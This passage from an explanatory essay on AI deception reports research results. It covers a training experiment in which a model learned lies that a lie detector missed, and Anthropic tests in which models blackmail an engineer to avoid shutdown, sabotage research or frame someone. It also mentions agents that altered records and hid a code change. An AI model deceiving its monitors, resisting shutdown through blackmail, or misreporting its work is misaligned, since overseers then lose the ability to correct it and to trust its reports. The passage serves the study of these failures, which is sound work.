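The average lie is worth more than telling the truth, which is worth 1, only if t is less than a third. When t is 57%, the average lie is worth 0.29, so lying indiscriminately would be a bad strategy. The model nonetheless lied almost all the time, because it had learned to tell lies that this particular detector missed. GRPO let it find those lies by trial and error, a crude version of the search in Soares's argument.

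How far training lets the model drift also matters. GRPO maximises

reward − β × (distance from the original model)

where the distance measures how much the probabilities of different replies have changed. Suppose that an undetected lie earns 2 and lies at a distance of 4, while the truth earns 1 at a distance of zero. With β = 0.1, the lie scores 1.6 and wins. With β = 0.3, it scores 0.8 and loses. In the experiment, with a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a high β brought deception close to zero, and a β below 0.05 produced undetected lies about 90% of the time. This safeguard depends on the original model being honest, and Cundy and Gleave note that developers now use ever lower values of β when they train reasoning models.

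A detector set to flag 1% of truthful replies caught about 91% of lies, but one set to flag only 0.1% caught about 68%. A developer who chose the lower setting to save reviewers' time could end up with a deceptive model instead of an honest one.

The detector in this experiment always read the activations of the original model, not those of the model in training. The experiment therefore shows that the trained model learned to write different lies, not that it learned to hide a conclusion in its own activations. Many of its lies also still scored higher than truthful replies, so a stricter cut-off would have caught more of them but raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate detector out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the one used in training.

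It is unclear what would happen with much stronger models. The researchers found no clear trend between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Lie detectors tend to work better on larger models, but larger models would probably also learn from fewer examples of a successful lie. More generally, penalising the thoughts a developer can see can teach a model to conceal them, as Baker and colleagues found in an earlier experiment with written reasoning.

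### Shaping what a model does with its conclusions

A developer can instead leave a model free to conclude that deception would work, and try to train it not to deceive people anyway. If this succeeds, deception no longer serves the model's goals, because honesty is one of them. Soares accepts this as a solution in principle.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several versions of this approach at Anthropic. They used three tests in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The blackmail test is the one in which an engineer who is about to shut the model down is having an affair. The table gives the average rate of bad behaviour for Claude Sonnet 4 after different kinds of extra training:

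| Extra training | Amount of text | Bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples that also discuss the AI's values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar situations helped surprisingly little. Examples in which the AI also explained its values worked much better, though its decisions were equally good. Data in which the AI only advised a user, and faced no dilemma of its own, did as well as 28 times as much text about temptations. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, the rate was 19%.

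After the advice training, the model could still infer that blackmail was possible. In one transcript, it wrote that it could threaten to expose the affair and that the evidence could destroy the engineer's marriage. It then rejected this as manipulative and accepted the shutdown. A model that had learned to drop every thought of blackmail might have made the same decision, but it would be less useful to someone who needed help recognising a blackmail attempt.

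Training directly on scenarios like the test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't have this training. The training also made the test a worse guide to the model's general behaviour.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a separate experiment, and the improvement survived a later round of reinforcement learning. Slocum and colleagues used the same technique to implant false beliefs. It may be more stable here because training can make a description of Claude as honest more accurate, but it can't make a false law of gravity true.

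Early documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained each of two models on documents about a different set of intended values, then gave both identical alignment training. The two models learned different values.

### How deep does the training go?

These models seem to adopt Claude's character only partly. Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Even Opus 4.5 answered some questions differently depending on whether the researchers asked what Claude thinks or what the model itself thinks. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models, and they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Cundy and Gleave's experiment included such a reward, for undetected lies.

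Anthropic's interpretability team was more pessimistic in December 2026. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is hard to reconcile with the more hopeful parts of *Teaching Claude Why*, though both can be true if good generalisation is possible but unreliable. After the original blackmail results had improved, Anthropic also described newer failures in simulated workplaces, including agents that altered records and hid a code change.

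Shaping a model's motives and penalising its thoughts can both generalise poorly. If a model is honest only in situations that resemble its training, its honesty is not very different from the trained aversion in Soares's story. Still, the evidence so far favours shaping motives, which worked in situations unlike the training data and doesn't give the model a detector to evade.

### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

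Good behaviour in current models can't settle whether Soares is right, because he also expects training against deception to look easy at first. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten measurable failures, including deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are encouraging but compatible with Soares's argument.

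Soares's argument is hard to refute because it predicts success now and failure later, but it does imply a trend that researchers can test. If they repeated the lie-detector experiment with stronger models and kept the detector's accuracy the same, more of the models should become deceptive. A detector that catches 80% of lies might be good enough for an 8-billion-parameter model but much too weak for a larger one. Stronger evidence for Soares would be a model that was honest about familiar tasks but evaded review after restating a task as a mathematical problem, with no recognisable thought of deception along the way.

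The opposite trend would favour his critics. If models endorse honesty, better reasoning should make them better at noticing when their own plans would mislead someone, including in tasks unlike their training. Researchers could test this by giving a model an abstract scheduling problem whose best solution happens to avoid human review, and asking it to carry out the schedule in a real workplace. A model that cares about oversight should notice the problem when it translates the solution back and tell someone, while a model with only a trained aversion to certain thoughts might carry out the plan. Researchers would have to run many versions and check for signs that the model suspected a test, since that suspicion alone might lead it to report the problem.
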